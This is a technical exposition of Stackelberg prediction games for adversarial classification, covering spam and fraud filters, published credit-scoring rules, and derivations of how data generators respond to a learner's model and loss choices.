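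The strict filter (the Nash action) is the safe choice here, and the lenient filter (the Stackelberg action) is better only if the data generator is likely enough to see it. If the data generator sees the filter with probability $p$, the lenient filter has an expected cost of $5 - 3p$, which is less than the strict filter's 4 once $p$ exceeds $\tfrac13$. The threshold is the same if a data generator who can't see the filter expects the lenient one and keeps its template, because the strict filter then has an expected cost of $1 + 3p$ and the lenient one has a cost of 2. So in this example the lenient filter can be the better choice even when the data generator probably won't see it. Other costs would give a different threshold, but a modeller can calculate it in the same way.

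### How a model becomes known

Brückner and colleagues call the assumption that the data generator has full information about the model "usually a pessimistic approximation of reality", because neither email providers nor credit card companies publish complete accounts of their defences. They are right that it usually overstates what fraudsters know, but it may not overstate the learner's losses, since a learner can gain when the data generator sees its model.

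Secrecy also tends not to last, since spammers can probe a filter. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) points out that information about a classifier may leak, that outsiders can often infer it from the classifier's decisions, and that regulation sometimes requires disclosure. Anyone who installs software on their own machine can inspect it.

Old versions of a model also reveal information. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, find that hiding the current classifier can worsen the decision-maker's performance when people respond to a weighted average of earlier ones instead. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) surveys several possibilities for how people learn about the rule, including learning from their peers. *The Disparate Effects of Partial Information in Bayesian Strategic Learning*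 (2025) assumes that people receive a noisy signal of the rule, from which some groups may learn more than others.

This recent theoretical work shows what would follow if people knew certain things about a model, but it doesn't measure what they know about any deployed one. A provider probably has better evidence in its own records. For instance, if the same spam starts getting through a few days after every release, somebody is likely to be studying the releases.

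### Fraud and intrusion detection

Card fraud doesn't have a single order of play either. A thief who has one stolen card and will lose it at the first alarm is in much the same position as the outbound spammer, so a simultaneous game fits. A group that works through hundreds of cards can learn from the alarms, and if the bank's model stays fixed in the meantime, the bank is the leader. If the bank can hold a payment for a day, it can examine the payment and adjust its model before releasing the money, so the data generator has moved first. The same bank may face all three situations, and it might reasonably model the one in which it loses the most money.

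For intrusion detection, the learner usually seems to lead. Brückner describes intruders as gathering information about their target before they try to get in. This suggests that the answer to the first question is yes, at least if the network relies on a commercial product that intruders can study elsewhere. A detector a firm builds for itself is harder to study. The answer to the third question is mostly no. Successful intruders cover their tracks, so the defender can't count on seeing the data before the damage is done. In a denial-of-service attack, where the attacker floods a service with requests, the damage happens while the data arrive.

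### Published scoring rules

The learner most clearly moves first when it publishes its rule. Hardt and colleagues give the example of a school that notices that pupils from homes with many books do well. If the school bases admission on the number of books at home, parents who know this can fill the attic with books that nobody will read.

In their game, the learner, called Jury, publishes a classifier $f$ that accepts (+1) or rejects (−1). The data generator, called Contestant, can then change its input from $x$ to $y$ at a cost $c(x, y)$. Going from rejection to acceptance is worth 2 to Contestant, so it makes the change only if the cost is below 2. Jury wants the decision to be right for the original $x$, so it gets no credit for accepting someone who only looks qualified after the change.

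Suppose, with invented numbers, that pupils from homes with more than 50 books are the qualified ones, that each extra book costs 0.04, and that parents will buy up to 49 books to get a child in. If the school publishes a threshold of 51 books, every family with at least 2 can reach it, and the rule is almost useless. If it publishes 100 instead, only families that already have at least 51 will reach it, because a family with 50 would have to spend exactly 2, which is more than parents are willing to spend. The school then admits exactly the qualified pupils, but their families have to buy as many as 49 useless books each.

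The higher threshold works only because families know about it. If it were secret and nobody bought books, the school would turn away every qualified pupil with fewer than 100 books. With the threshold at 51, secrecy would help, since nobody would know what to buy. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* describes the "price of opacity", which compares the errors under a hidden rule with those under a visible one and can be positive or negative. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026) lets the learner choose both the rule and how much of it to reveal. In its model, people who know only that the rule is one of several prepare for the worst one.

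Hardt and colleagues' game has the same order of play as Brückner and Scheffer's, but their results cover different costs. For costs of the form $\max\{0,\, c_2(y) - c_1(x)\}$, which include the price of books, they give an efficient algorithm and show that it gets arbitrarily close to the best possible accuracy. Brückner and Scheffer's squared distance doesn't have this form. For costs in general, Hardt and colleagues prove that even getting near the best rule is computationally intractable. On spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, their method beat a support vector machine (a standard linear classifier) even when there was little gaming and their estimate of the spammers' costs was off.

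A large scoring rule of this kind became public in Germany in March 2026, when the credit bureau Schufa disclosed how it calculates its score. According to Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Neuer SCHUFA-Score* (2026), this was the first such disclosure, and it lets people work out their own score from twelve criteria. mobiFlip's *Neuer SCHUFA-Score* lists the points for each. An identity check is worth 38 points, which would lift someone from 740 to 778 and from the class "good" to "excellent". Twenty years at the same address are worth up to 94 points, which nobody can gain quickly.

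Some ways of raising a credit score have little to do with whether a person repays loans. Vogt (2026), in *SCHUFA-Geheimnis gelüftet*, passes on the advice to bunch applications for new accounts together, because Schufa counts several enquiries within 28 days as one. He also recommends paying bills on time, but someone who starts doing that may really have become a better borrower. Hardt and colleagues' game does not model this kind of improvement, because the correct decision always depends on the original input.

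Even here the data generator doesn't see everything. Hesse (2026) reports in *Neuer Schufa-Score* that reporters from the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung found Schufa running other models alongside the published one, including a separate score for mortgages. Schufa denies being less open than it claims, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz* (2026). *Neuer Schufa Score*, an article on the German site Gegen Hartz, reports that only about a quarter of the firms that used Schufa's older industry scores had begun to receive the new one, and that the rest have until the end of 2028 to switch. Lenders also apply their own rules and look at other data, such as income. An applicant who can compute the published score exactly may therefore still not know how the lender will decide on the loan.

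## Writing down the game and deriving the response

Once a modeller has decided that the learner leads, they have to write down the function each player tries to minimise. Brückner and Scheffer start from the ordinary training objective, let the data generator alter the messages in it, and give the data generator an objective of its own.

### Two cost functions

Both players care about their average loss on future mail, but neither can calculate it because that mail depends on choices they haven't made yet. Brückner decides against describing the whole distribution of future mail, because this would complicate the model a great deal and classifiers that rely on such descriptions tend to be weaker than those that only learn to tell the classes apart.

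Instead, he and Scheffer represent a change in the mail by its effect on the messages the learner already has. Message $x_i$ becomes $x_i'$ and keeps its label $y_i$. If senders take to writing "l0ttery", the altered sample consists of last year's messages with "l0ttery" in place of "lottery". With $x'$ standing for the whole altered sample, the learner's cost is

$$\theta_L(w, x') = \sum_{i=1}^n c_{L,i}\,\ell_L\big(w^\top\phi(x_i'),\, y_i\big) + \frac{\rho_L}{2}\|w\|^2.$$

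The positive numbers $c_{L,i}$ add up to 1 and measure how much each message matters to the learner. A provider with two invoices and two spam messages might give each invoice $\tfrac38$ and each spam message $\tfrac18$, because blocking an invoice can lose the provider a customer, while a delivered spam message mostly takes up storage. If every $c_{L,i}$ is $\tfrac1n$ and nobody alters the messages, this is the ordinary training problem.

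The data generator's cost has the same shape, but its penalty is on changes to the messages:

$$\theta_D(w, x') = \sum_{i=1}^n c_{D,i}\,\ell_D\big(w^\top\phi(x_i'),\, y_i\big) + \frac{\rho_D}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^n \|\phi(x_i') - \phi(x_i)\|^2.$$

The first sum is the data generator's loss from the scores its messages receive. The factors $c_{D,i}$ allow for differences among the many senders this player represents, since a blocked message hurts some far more than others. The second sum is the transformation cost, and $\rho_D$ sets its weight. As $\rho_D$ increases, the sender goes from rewriting almost anything to hardly changing his templates.

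Brückner and Scheffer want the transformation cost to reflect how much a change damages the information in a message. Squared distance measures this only crudely. If each dictionary word is one feature, deleting "hello" from an advertisement for pills has the same transformation cost as deleting the name of the pill.

The altered sample is still last year's sample, with its chance features, so the learner keeps its penalty on large weights. Brückner and Scheffer warn against mistaking the altered sample for test data, and it doesn't forecast next year's messages. The sample also limits what the data generator can do. The labels are fixed, so the data generator can't turn spam into legitimate mail. That seems right, since an advertisement for pills remains unwanted however its sender words it. But the number of messages and the factors $c_{L,i}$ are also fixed, so the data generator can't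 send more spam, whereas a real spammer who finds that one message in ten gets through may send ten times as many.

### Two levels

Backward induction on these two costs gives the bilevel problem

$$\min_w\; \max_{x'}\; \theta_L(w, x') \quad\text{subject to}\quad x' \in \arg\min_{x''}\, \theta_D(w, x'').$$

The constraint is the data generator's own optimisation problem, which has to be solved again for every $w$. The maximum is the pessimistic rule for ties. As Brückner points out, it runs only over the alterations that are best for the data generator, whereas the similar maximum in worst-case robust learning runs over every alteration the data generator could make.

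Problems of this kind are NP-hard even if all the costs and constraints are linear, so no known algorithm solves every large instance in a reasonable time. The limited set of messages that a sender can write adds another difficulty. Suppose a sender can only keep the word "lottery" or delete it. He keeps it while its weight is low and starts to delete it at some threshold. The learner's cost jumps at that threshold, so a method that improves $w$ in small steps by following the slope of the cost gets no information about the cost on the other side.

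### Which way a message moves

Brückner and Scheffer avoid the jumps by letting the data generator choose features directly. Its cost depends on a message only through $\phi(x_i')$. Suppose that for every vector $u$ of $m$ real numbers there is some message with exactly those features, or in mathematical terms that $\phi$ is onto (surjective). Then choosing a message amounts to choosing a vector, and the data generator can treat each message separately:

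$$\min_{u\in\mathbb{R}^m}\; c_{D,i}\,\ell_D(w^\top u,\, y_i) + \frac{\rho_D}{2n}\|u - \phi(x_i)\|^2.$$

The theorem also requires $\ell_D$ to be convex in the score and to have a continuous slope. Together with the squared distance, these conditions make the features of the best response unique, so the inner maximum can be removed from the learner's problem.

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to $u$ is zero. If $\ell_D'$ is the slope of the loss with respect to the score, then

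$$c_{D,i}\,\ell_D'(w^\top u,\, y_i)\,w + \frac{\rho_D}{n}\big(u - \phi(x_i)\big) = 0,$$

and rearranging gives

$$u = \phi(x_i) + \tau_i w, \qquad \tau_i = -\frac{n\,c_{D,i}}{\rho_D}\,\ell_D'(w^\top u,\, y_i).$$

So every message moves along the weight vector $w$, and only the length and sign of the step differ from one message to the next. A step at right angles to $w$ adds to the sender's penalty without changing the score, so moving along $w$ changes the score by a given amount with the least penalty. For a sender who wants low scores, the slope is positive and $\tau_i$ is negative, so he subtracts most from the features with the largest positive weights and adds most to those with the most negative weights.

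The size of the step depends on how much the sender would gain from a slightly lower score. If he would gain a lot, the slope is steep and the step is long. If the message is already sure to arrive, the slope may be close to zero, in which case he barely changes it. A larger penalty on change, $\rho_D$, shortens every step.

The formula for $\tau_i$ still contains $u$, which itself depends on $\tau_i$. But $u$ enters only through the score, and after the move the score is

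$$w^\top u = w^\top\phi(x_i) + \tau_i\|w\|^2.$$

That leaves one equation with one unknown number for each message:

$$\tau_i = -\frac{n\,c_{D,i}}{\rho_D}\,\ell_D'\big(w^\top\phi(x_i) + \tau_i\|w\|^2,\; y_i\big).$$

The equation has exactly one solution for any given $w$. As $\tau_i$ grows, the left side grows, while the right side stays level or falls because the slope of a convex function never decreases.

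The learner can now put the altered scores into its own cost, and the two levels become one:

$$\min_{w,\,\tau_1,\dots,\tau_n}\; \sum_{i=1}^n c_{L,i}\,\ell_L\big(w^\top\phi(x_i) + \tau_i\|w\|^2,\; y_i\big) + \frac{\rho_L}{2}\|w\|^2,$$

subject to the equation for $\tau_i$ for every $i$. The step sizes appear here as if the learner could choose them, but the constraints leave only one value of each for any $w$. Brückner and Scheffer's theorem is that a solution of this problem gives a Stackelberg equilibrium. The learner plays the optimal $w$, and the data generator answers with messages whose features are $\phi(x_i) + \tau_i w$.

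The result replaces a search over $n$ altered messages, each with perhaps thousands of features, with a search over $n$ numbers. The problem is still not convex in general, so a solver may find only a local optimum. *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality* (2026) addresses this difficulty for games with squared losses, where the data provider pushes each prediction towards a target of its own.

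### One message with one feature

A case small enough to solve by hand shows how the response changes the learner's choice. Take a single spam message with a single feature, whose value is 6 before anyone alters it, and let the sender set it to any real number $x'$. The learner's loss is minus the score, the data generator's loss is the score, and all factors and penalties equal 1. The costs are

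$$\theta_L = -wx' + \tfrac12 w^2, \qquad \theta_D = wx' + \tfrac12(x' - 6)^2.$$

The slope of the data generator's loss is 1, so $\tau = -1$ and the response is $x' = 6 - w$. For each unit of weight the learner adds, the data generator lowers the feature by one unit.

A learner that ignores the response minimises $-6w + \tfrac12w^2$, so it chooses $w = 6$ and expects a cost of $-18$. The sender then reduces the feature to 0, which makes the message's score 0 too. The learner's actual cost is therefore just the penalty on its weight, $\tfrac12 \cdot 6^2 = 18$.

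If the players move simultaneously, the learner's best response to $x'$ is $w = x'$. Combining this with $x' = 6 - w$ gives $w = 3$ and $x' = 3$.

A learner that leads puts the response into its cost before minimising:

$$-w(6 - w) + \tfrac12w^2 = -6w + \tfrac32w^2.$$

The minimum is at $w = 2$, and the sender responds with $x' = 4$. After the response, the costs in the three cases are as follows.

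| | Weight $w$ | Altered feature $x'$ | Learner's cost | Data generator's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Learner ignores the response** | 6 | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| **Simultaneous play** | 3 | 3 | −4.5 | 13.5 |
| **Learner leads** | 2 | 4 | −6 | 10 |

Both players do better when the learner leads than in simultaneous play. The learner gains by choosing a lower weight, whereas the leader of von Stackelberg's two firms gained by producing more, which hurt the follower. Raising $w$ from 2 to 3 would increase the message's score after the response only from 8 to 9, but the penalty on the weight from 2 to 4.5. The sender benefits from the lower weight because his message scores less and he rewrites less.

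As with the firms, the leader would like to change its choice after the follower responds, because a weight of 4 would lower its cost to $-8$ against $x' = 4$.

The leader's problem is also the ordinary training problem with a penalty three times as strong, so in this example a better choice of $\rho_L$ could replace the game. This is partly because the example contains only spam. When the sample also contains legitimate messages, a sender who wants low scores also lowers the scores of the legitimate ones. This helps the learner, and a stronger penalty on the weights would not reproduce that effect.

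### When the sender's effort counts as the learner's gain

The two losses in the example, $-wx'$ and $wx'$, are opposites, but the game isn't zero-sum because each player's objective also includes a penalty that the other's doesn't offset. Brückner notes that his general model with opposite losses is likewise zero-sum only if $\rho_L$ and $\rho_D$ are both 0.

To make the example zero-sum, one can credit the sender's transformation cost to the learner and the learner's penalty to the sender. The learner's cost becomes

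$$\theta = -wx' + \tfrac12w^2 - \tfrac12(x' - 6)^2,$$

and the data generator's is $-\theta$. The sender's response is still $x' = 6 - w$, because the term he has gained doesn't depend on $x'$. A learner that leads now faces $-6w + w^2$ and chooses $w = 3$. If the sender leads instead, he knows that the learner will answer with $w = x'$, so he maximises $-\tfrac12x'^2 - \tfrac12(x' - 6)^2$. He chooses $x' = 3$, and the learner again plays $w = 3$. The value of $\theta$ is $-9$ in either order, as one would expect of a zero-sum game with a saddle point.

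This is the same $w = 3$ as in simultaneous play with the original costs, because adding a term to a player's cost that depends only on the other player's action never changes its best responses, and so can't change the Nash equilibria. The added term does change what a leader should do, because the leader's action affects the follower's action, which determines the term. A learner that counts the sender's effort as a gain therefore sets a higher weight to make him work more. By its own accounting it reaches $-9$, but half of that is the sender's rewriting cost of 4.5. The learner's actual cost is $-4.5$, when it could have achieved $-6$.

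A modeller who makes the worst-case assumption in this form therefore gives up everything the learner could have gained by leading. The size of that gain depends on the numbers, but the example shows that opposite losses alone don't justify a zero-sum model.

### Points that no email occupies

In the example the feature could take any real value, so $\phi$ was onto. With real mail $\phi$ is never onto, because an email is a finite string of characters and there are only countably many such strings, too few to cover even a line.

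That argument is more than a technicality because, for binary word features, there is usually no message close to the point the theorem requires. A dictionary of $d$ words gives at most $2^d$ feature vectors, which are the corners of a $d$-dimensional cube, and a step along $w$ normally ends between the corners or outside the cube. For example, the theorem allows the data generator to lower the feature for "lottery" from 1 to 0.7, which would mean deleting three tenths of the word. It also allows the feature to go from 0 to a negative number, which would mean removing the word from a message that never contained it.

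The theorem lets the sender change a word's value freely. Restricting him to keeping or deleting the word can raise or lower the resulting score. Suppose "lottery" has weight 3 and occurs in the message, every $c_{D,i}$ is $\tfrac1n$, and his loss is the score itself, so that $\tau = -1/\rho_D$. Deleting the word lowers the score by 3 and adds a penalty of $\rho_D/2$ on the same scale, so he deletes it if $\rho_D$ is below 6.

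| Price of change $\rho_D$ | "Lottery" feature in the theorem | Fall in score in the theorem | Fall in score if the sender must keep or delete the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10** | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0 |
| **5** | 0.4 | 1.8 | 3 |
| **2** | −0.5 | 4.5 | 3 |

At a price of 10, the theorem predicts too large a change, because a real sender would leave the word alone. At 5 it predicts too small a change, and at 2 it predicts that the score falls by more than the word contributed.

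In 2011 Brückner and Scheffer called the problem they solved a special case of the bilevel problem. A year later Brückner called it a relaxed version, which is a better description for spam filtering. Relaxing a problem means dropping some of its constraints. In an ordinary minimisation this can only lower the minimum, so the result is a lower bound on the true one. Here the relaxation gives the data generator more freedom. Its cost can only fall, but the learner's may rise or fall, as the table shows, so the learner's cost in the relaxed game is neither an upper nor a lower bound on its cost in the original game.

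Brückner's general definition of a prediction game doesn't fit the premise either. It requires each player's action set to be compact, so numerical data must be bounded. A continuous feature map then produces bounded features too, so it can't be onto.

Changing the features doesn't necessarily make the set of possible messages continuous. Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2024), in *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation*, read the 2011 paper as using a feature map such as principal component analysis to move word vectors into a continuous space. Principal component analysis gives each message new coordinates that can be any real numbers, but the $2^d$ word vectors still yield at most $2^d$ points, with gaps between them.

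Even when the data are continuous, the computed response can be impossible if some features depend on others. A bank might describe a card payment by the logarithm of its amount, which a thief can set to almost any value within his limit. If the bank adds the square of this number as a second feature, the possible payments lie on a curve in the plane. A step along $w$ will usually leave the curve and end at a point whose second feature isn't the square of its first.

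A simpler case is the constant feature, equal to 1, that many linear classifiers add to every message. Its weight $b$ shifts the threshold between the classes. No sender can change the feature, but in the theorem it moves along with the rest. With one word of weight 1, $b = 2$ and $\tau = -\tfrac12$, the score falls by $\tfrac12(1^2 + 2^2) = 2.5$, and 2 of that comes from changing the constant.

An easy way to repair this error is to let $v$ contain all the weights except $b$ and derive the response with only the features that $v$ weights free to move. The step is then $\tau_i v$, the score changes by $\tau_i\|v\|^2$, and $\|v\|^2$ replaces $\|w\|^2$ wherever it multiplies a step size. The learner can still decide separately whether to penalise $b$. Binary words have no equally simple repair, because restricting a feature to 0 and 1 brings back the jumps, whereas holding it constant leaves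 a flat space to move in.

A modeller can at least inspect the altered sample to see how unrealistic it is. Brückner counts added words by summing all the increases in the word features, and deleted words by summing all the decreases. With the lowest penalty on changes he tried, 4, the average spam message gained 14.6 words and lost 17.6 in one version of the game. That gain could be about fifteen whole words, or a tenth of a word for each of 146 words. In the second case, rounding every feature back to 0 or 1 would restore the original message, and the filter would have been trained against fractional changes that no sender could make.

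A modeller can also solve the game without seeing the altered messages. The single-level problem depends on $w$ only through the scores and $\|w\|^2$, and the modeller can compute both from a kernel, a function that measures how similar two messages are, without writing down any features. Brückner and Scheffer see no drawback in this, since the learner wants the filter and not the altered sample. But without the altered messages, the modeller loses the easiest way to check whether the generator's response makes sense.

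### Keeping the data generator among real messages

Later work has tried to keep the generated data closer to messages that someone could send. Benfield and colleagues keep the original binary word features. Their adversary chooses the parameters of a probability distribution over messages instead of altering particular messages, and the learner trains on draws from that distribution together with unaltered data. Because the parameters vary continuously, the adversary's objective has a gradient even though each word is either present or absent. In practice they use a continuous approximation to the binary draws, so the generated features are only nearly binary.

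In return, they can no longer assume a single best response. Their adversary can change its data without penalty, and they don't assume a convex loss, so quite different distributions may serve the adversary equally well. The inner maximum then matters again, because the learner has to prepare for the most harmful of these distributions. In their experiments on spam and fake reviews, the resulting classifiers predicted later data more accurately than Brückner and Scheffer's. *A Single-Loop Gradient Algorithm for Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization via Smooth Approximation* (2025) also keeps the maximum, in a model where everyone who writes an email wants it to pass as legitimate.

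An adversary that faces no penalty for changing its data may produce nonsense, though. Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation* with a message warning that the recipient's account "has been compromised". They use the language model BERT to turn messages into vectors of 128 numbers, and train a classifier on them. Rewording the warning to say that the account "is in danger" gets it past the classifier and gives the adversary a loss of 0.869. A string of meaningless letters gives a loss of only 0.443, so an adversary that only minimises its loss would send the letters.

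Their remedy is to limit how far a vector can move. The cosine similarity of two vectors depends on the angle between them and is 1 if they point in the same direction. It is 0.992 between the original warning and the reworded one, and 0.735 between the original warning and the meaningless letters. Requiring a similarity above 0.9 therefore allows the first change and forbids the second. Brückner and Scheffer's transformation cost also discourages distant moves, but their proof relies on squared distance being convex, and cosine similarity isn't.

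The limit rules out the meaningless letters, but the adversary can still choose any vector within a certain angle of the original, and nothing guarantees that a sentence exists for that vector. Because the limit applies only to the angle, it would not by itself stop the adversary from making the vector arbitrarily long.

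## Choosing the data generator's loss

The transformation cost describes what senders pay for changing their mail. The other part of the data generator's cost, the loss $\ell_D$, describes what they hope to get from the change. In choosing it, a modeller states what they believe senders want. Brückner and Scheffer worked out three candidates for a message with score $z$ and label $y$:

- The worst-case loss, $-\ell_L(z, y)$, describes senders who want the filter to be wrong.
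- The linear loss, $z$, describes senders who always want a lower score, however low it already is.
- The logistic loss, $\log(1 + e^z)$, describes senders who want their mail delivered and have little reason to change it further once delivery is safe.

A sender's step is proportional to the slope of $\ell_D$ at the message's final score, so senders behave quite differently under the three losses. Suppose the learner uses the logistic loss $\log(1 + e^{-yz})$ (as in Brückner and Scheffer's experiments), every factor $c_{D,i}$ is $\tfrac1n$, and $\|w\|^2 = 2\rho_D$. A message with original score $z_0$ then has the final score $z$ that solves $z = z_0 - 2\,\ell_D'(z, y)$.

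| Message and original score | Score after worst-case response | Score after linear response | Score after logistic response |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Spam, 5** | 4.99 | 3 | 3.09 |
| **Spam, 1** | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| **Spam, −3** | −4.99 | −5 | −3.09 |
| **Legitimate, −1** | 0 | −3 | −1.40 |

The linear sender lowers every score by 2. The logistic sender lowers scores most for spam that the filter blocks and barely changes spam that already gets through. The worst-case sender makes its largest changes to spam that already gets through, because the learner's loss is nearly flat where the filter is confidently right and steepest where it is badly wrong.

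### Worst-case loss

Under the worst-case loss, a spammer leaves his blocked messages alone and improves the ones that already get through, which no spammer would do. Even more strangely, honest senders rewrite their mail to get it blocked, as the last row of the table shows. The loss might describe a saboteur who wants to discredit the filter, but only if he also writes the legitimate mail.

The theorem that reduced the game to a single level also doesn't apply to this loss, because it requires $\ell_D$ to be convex, and the negative of a convex loss is convex only if the loss is a straight line. With the logistic loss, the response is still unique as long as $\|w\|^2 < 4\rho_D$, which is why the table has definite entries. With the hinge loss and the same $\|w\|^2 = 2\rho_D$, the response may not be unique. A sender whose spam scores 2 is indifferent between leaving the score there, which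 gives the learner a loss of 0, and lowering it to 0, which gives the learner a loss of 1.

Brückner and Scheffer therefore return to the bilevel problem and replace the price of a change with a limit on it. If each message can move at most a distance $r$ at no charge, the sender simply maximises the learner's loss, and the game becomes a minimax problem:

$$\min_w\; \sum_{i=1}^n c_{L,i} \max_{\|u - \phi(x_i)\| \le r} \ell_L(w^\top u, y_i) + \frac{\rho_L}{2}\|w\|^2.$$

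(In his thesis, Brückner describes this set of permitted messages as a ball but prints the inequality the wrong way round, which would put them outside it.) With the hinge loss, the most harmful move is straight along $w$, against the label. It changes the score by $r\|w\|$, so the loss on each message becomes

$$\max\big(0,\; 1 - y_i\, w^\top\phi(x_i) + r\|w\|\big).$$

This is a variant of the support vector machine (SVM) for invariances, which Teo, Globerson and colleagues developed for a more general purpose in *Convex Learning with Invariances*. An invariance is a change to an input that should not change its label, such as tilting a handwritten digit or writing "V1agra" for "Viagra". The modeller has to limit the changes, because a 6 rotated far enough becomes a 9. The learner then trains against the most harmful change to each training example within those limits.

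In one respect, the worst-case problem is easier to solve than the games the theorem covers. Teo and colleagues prove that their loss is convex in the classifier for any set of permitted changes, because a maximum of convex functions is convex, so a solver can't get stuck at a local optimum that isn't global. They also don't need $\phi$ to be onto, only a procedure that finds the most harmful change. In their spam example, the adversary may multiply the counts of at most $K$ words by factors between, for example, 0.5 and 1.5. A range of 0 to 1 lets the adversary delete words. Teo and colleagues also allow a smaller loss for mistakes made after an extreme change. They have over-exposed photographs in mind, but this would also suit an advertisement too garbled to read.

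Limiting how far a sender can change a message is not quite equivalent to penalising the change. Brückner points out that for every finite $\rho_D$ there is a limit that leads to the same change. That is true for a given $w$, but with the hinge loss and equal factors, a sender who faces a penalty and still decides to change his message moves it by $\|w\|/\rho_D$. The matching limit therefore depends on $w$, which the learner is still choosing. If the learner doubles its weights, a sender who faces a penalty moves his message twice as far, but a sender with a fixed limit does not.

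### Linear loss

The linear loss has a slope of 1 everywhere, so the step no longer depends on the message's score:

$$\tau_i = -\frac{n\,c_{D,i}}{\rho_D}.$$

If the factors are equal, every score falls by $\kappa = \|w\|^2/\rho_D$. If the learner uses the hinge loss, its loss on message $i$ is then $\max(0,\, 1 - y_i(w^\top\phi(x_i) - \kappa))$. This is zero for spam whose original score is at least $1 + \kappa$ and for legitimate mail whose original score is at most $-(1 - \kappa)$. With $\|w\|^2 = 2$ and $\rho_D = 4$, zero loss requires an original score of at least 1.5 for spam and at most $-0.5$ for legitimate mail.

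Brückner and Scheffer find this intuitive, since spam varies a lot and needs a wider margin than legitimate mail, which hardly changes. The wider margin for spam makes sense, but their explanation for legitimate mail contradicts the model, in which that margin shrinks because the learner expects honest senders to lower their scores by $\kappa$ as well. If $\kappa$ is 1.5, the learner tolerates a score of 0.5 for an invoice because it expects the sender to lower it to $-1$. If the sender changes nothing, the filter blocks the invoice.

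The loss can depend on the label, so a modeller can keep legitimate messages where they are by setting $\ell_D$ to $z$ for spam and to 0 for legitimate mail. Both functions are convex with a continuous slope, so the theorem still applies. The margins are then $1 + \kappa$ for spam and 1 for legitimate mail.

### The SVM with uneven margins

Li and Shawe-Taylor had already proposed unequal margins in *The SVM With Uneven Margins And Chinese Document Categorisation*, for sorting documents by topic when a topic has only a few examples. Those examples may cover only a small part of the topic, so it helps to keep the boundary further away from them. Brückner and Scheffer claim that their game with linear loss is equivalent to an SVM with unequal margins, in that every choice of $\kappa$ in one corresponds to some choice of parameters in the other. They say the only difference is a "syntactic"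 one in how $\kappa$ is defined.

The difference matters because in the SVM $\kappa$ is a fixed number, while in the game it grows with the weights. Let $g_i$ be 1 for messages that fall short of their margin, 0 for those beyond it, and some value in between for those exactly on it. With $\kappa$ fixed and a penalty of strength $\rho$, the best weights satisfy

$$\rho\, w = \sum_{i=1}^n c_{L,i}\, g_i\, y_i\, \phi(x_i).$$

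In the game, the derivative of $\kappa$ with respect to $w$ is $2w/\rho_D$, which adds a term proportional to $w$:

$$\Big(\rho_L + \frac{2}{\rho_D}\sum_{i=1}^n c_{L,i}\, g_i\, y_i\Big)\, w = \sum_{i=1}^n c_{L,i}\, g_i\, y_i\, \phi(x_i).$$

The two conditions agree only if $\rho$ equals the whole bracket. Translating the game into an SVM therefore requires changing the strength of the penalty as well as the margins. With each message weighted by its factor, the penalty goes up if more spam than legitimate mail falls short, and down if more legitimate mail than spam does. This is why the penalty tripled in the earlier example with one spam message.

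Sometimes no valid game corresponds to the SVM. Take one spam message with a single feature equal to 1, and let $\kappa = 1$ and $\rho = 0.6$. The SVM minimises $\max(0, 2 - w) + 0.3w^2$, which gives $w = \tfrac53$. For the game to have $\kappa = 1$ at that weight, $\rho_D$ must be $\tfrac{25}{9}$, and the matching $\rho_L$ is then $0.6 - 0.72 = -0.12$. A negative penalty isn't allowed, and even with no penalty the learner in this game would choose a weight of only 1.39. The translation from game to SVM works more often because it only requires the bracket to be positive. The SVM's problem is convex, so any weights that satisfy its first-order condition solve it.

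The result is simpler if the filter has a separate constant $b$ that senders can't change and the learner doesn't penalise. If all scores fall by the same $\kappa$, the learner can add $\kappa$ to $b$, which recovers the ordinary SVM problem. The solution then has the same other weights $v$ as the ordinary SVM, but $b$ is higher by $\|v\|^2/\rho_D$, so the filter blocks mail at a lower score. Brückner and Scheffer's classifier has no separate constant, so this simplification doesn't apply to it.

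Li and Shawe-Taylor prove a matching result for their method, the SVM with uneven margins. If the model includes a constant, it is equivalent to an ordinary SVM with a shifted threshold, after rescaling the weights and the penalty. So if only spam moves, the game leads to a stronger penalty and a shifted threshold, and a provider could find the same filter by tuning those two settings of an ordinary SVM. In this case the linear loss offers a reason for choosing particular settings but doesn't produce a new kind of filter.

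In Li and Shawe-Taylor's experiments, shifting the threshold of an ordinary SVM gave most of the benefit of uneven margins. They measured the F-measure, which combines the share of selected documents that belong to a topic with the share of the topic's documents that the classifier finds. Averaged over 90 topics of Reuters news, it was 0.401 for the ordinary SVM and 0.650 for the SVM with uneven margins. The ordinary SVM reached 0.644 when they chose its threshold after training by cross-validation, which tests each setting on held-out parts of the training data. News agencies don't try to evade topic classifiers, though, so these results don't show how well either method works against spammers.

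### Logistic loss

A sender's most natural loss would be 1 if the filter blocks a message and 0 if it doesn't, for honest and abusive senders alike. Because this loss jumps at the threshold, Brückner replaces it with the logistic loss, which is smooth and convex. The slope is $1/(1 + e^{-z})$, so the step solves

$$\tau_i = -\frac{n\,c_{D,i}}{\rho_D}\cdot\frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-w^\top\phi(x_i) - \tau_i\|w\|^2\big)}.$$

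The solver has to find this step numerically for each message. The step is always shorter than the linear sender's, though the two are nearly equal for firmly blocked mail. The learner can no longer describe the response by a single $\kappa$, because each message moves by its own amount.

The smooth loss still differs from the one it replaces. With $\|w\|^2 = 2\rho_D$, as in the table, lowering a score by $d$ carries a penalty of $d^2/4$, on a scale where delivery is worth 1, so a sender who only counted deliveries would lower a score by at most 2. He would bring spam with a score of 1 just below the threshold and leave spam with a score of 5 unchanged. The logistic sender lowers the score of 5 to 3.09, but the filter still blocks the message. This effort is wasted if he knows the threshold, but it seems reasonable if he isn't sure where the threshold lies or if his mail must also pass other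 providers' filters.

Honest senders hardly move under this loss because their mail usually has a low score already. Brückner and Scheffer checked this by counting the words the data generator added at different prices of change, with $\rho_L$ fixed:

| Price of change $\rho_D$ | Words added per spam message | Words added per legitimate message |
|---|---|---|
| **4** | 14.6 | 1.4 |
| **16** | 9.9 | 0.3 |
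| **64** | 7.1 | 0.0 |
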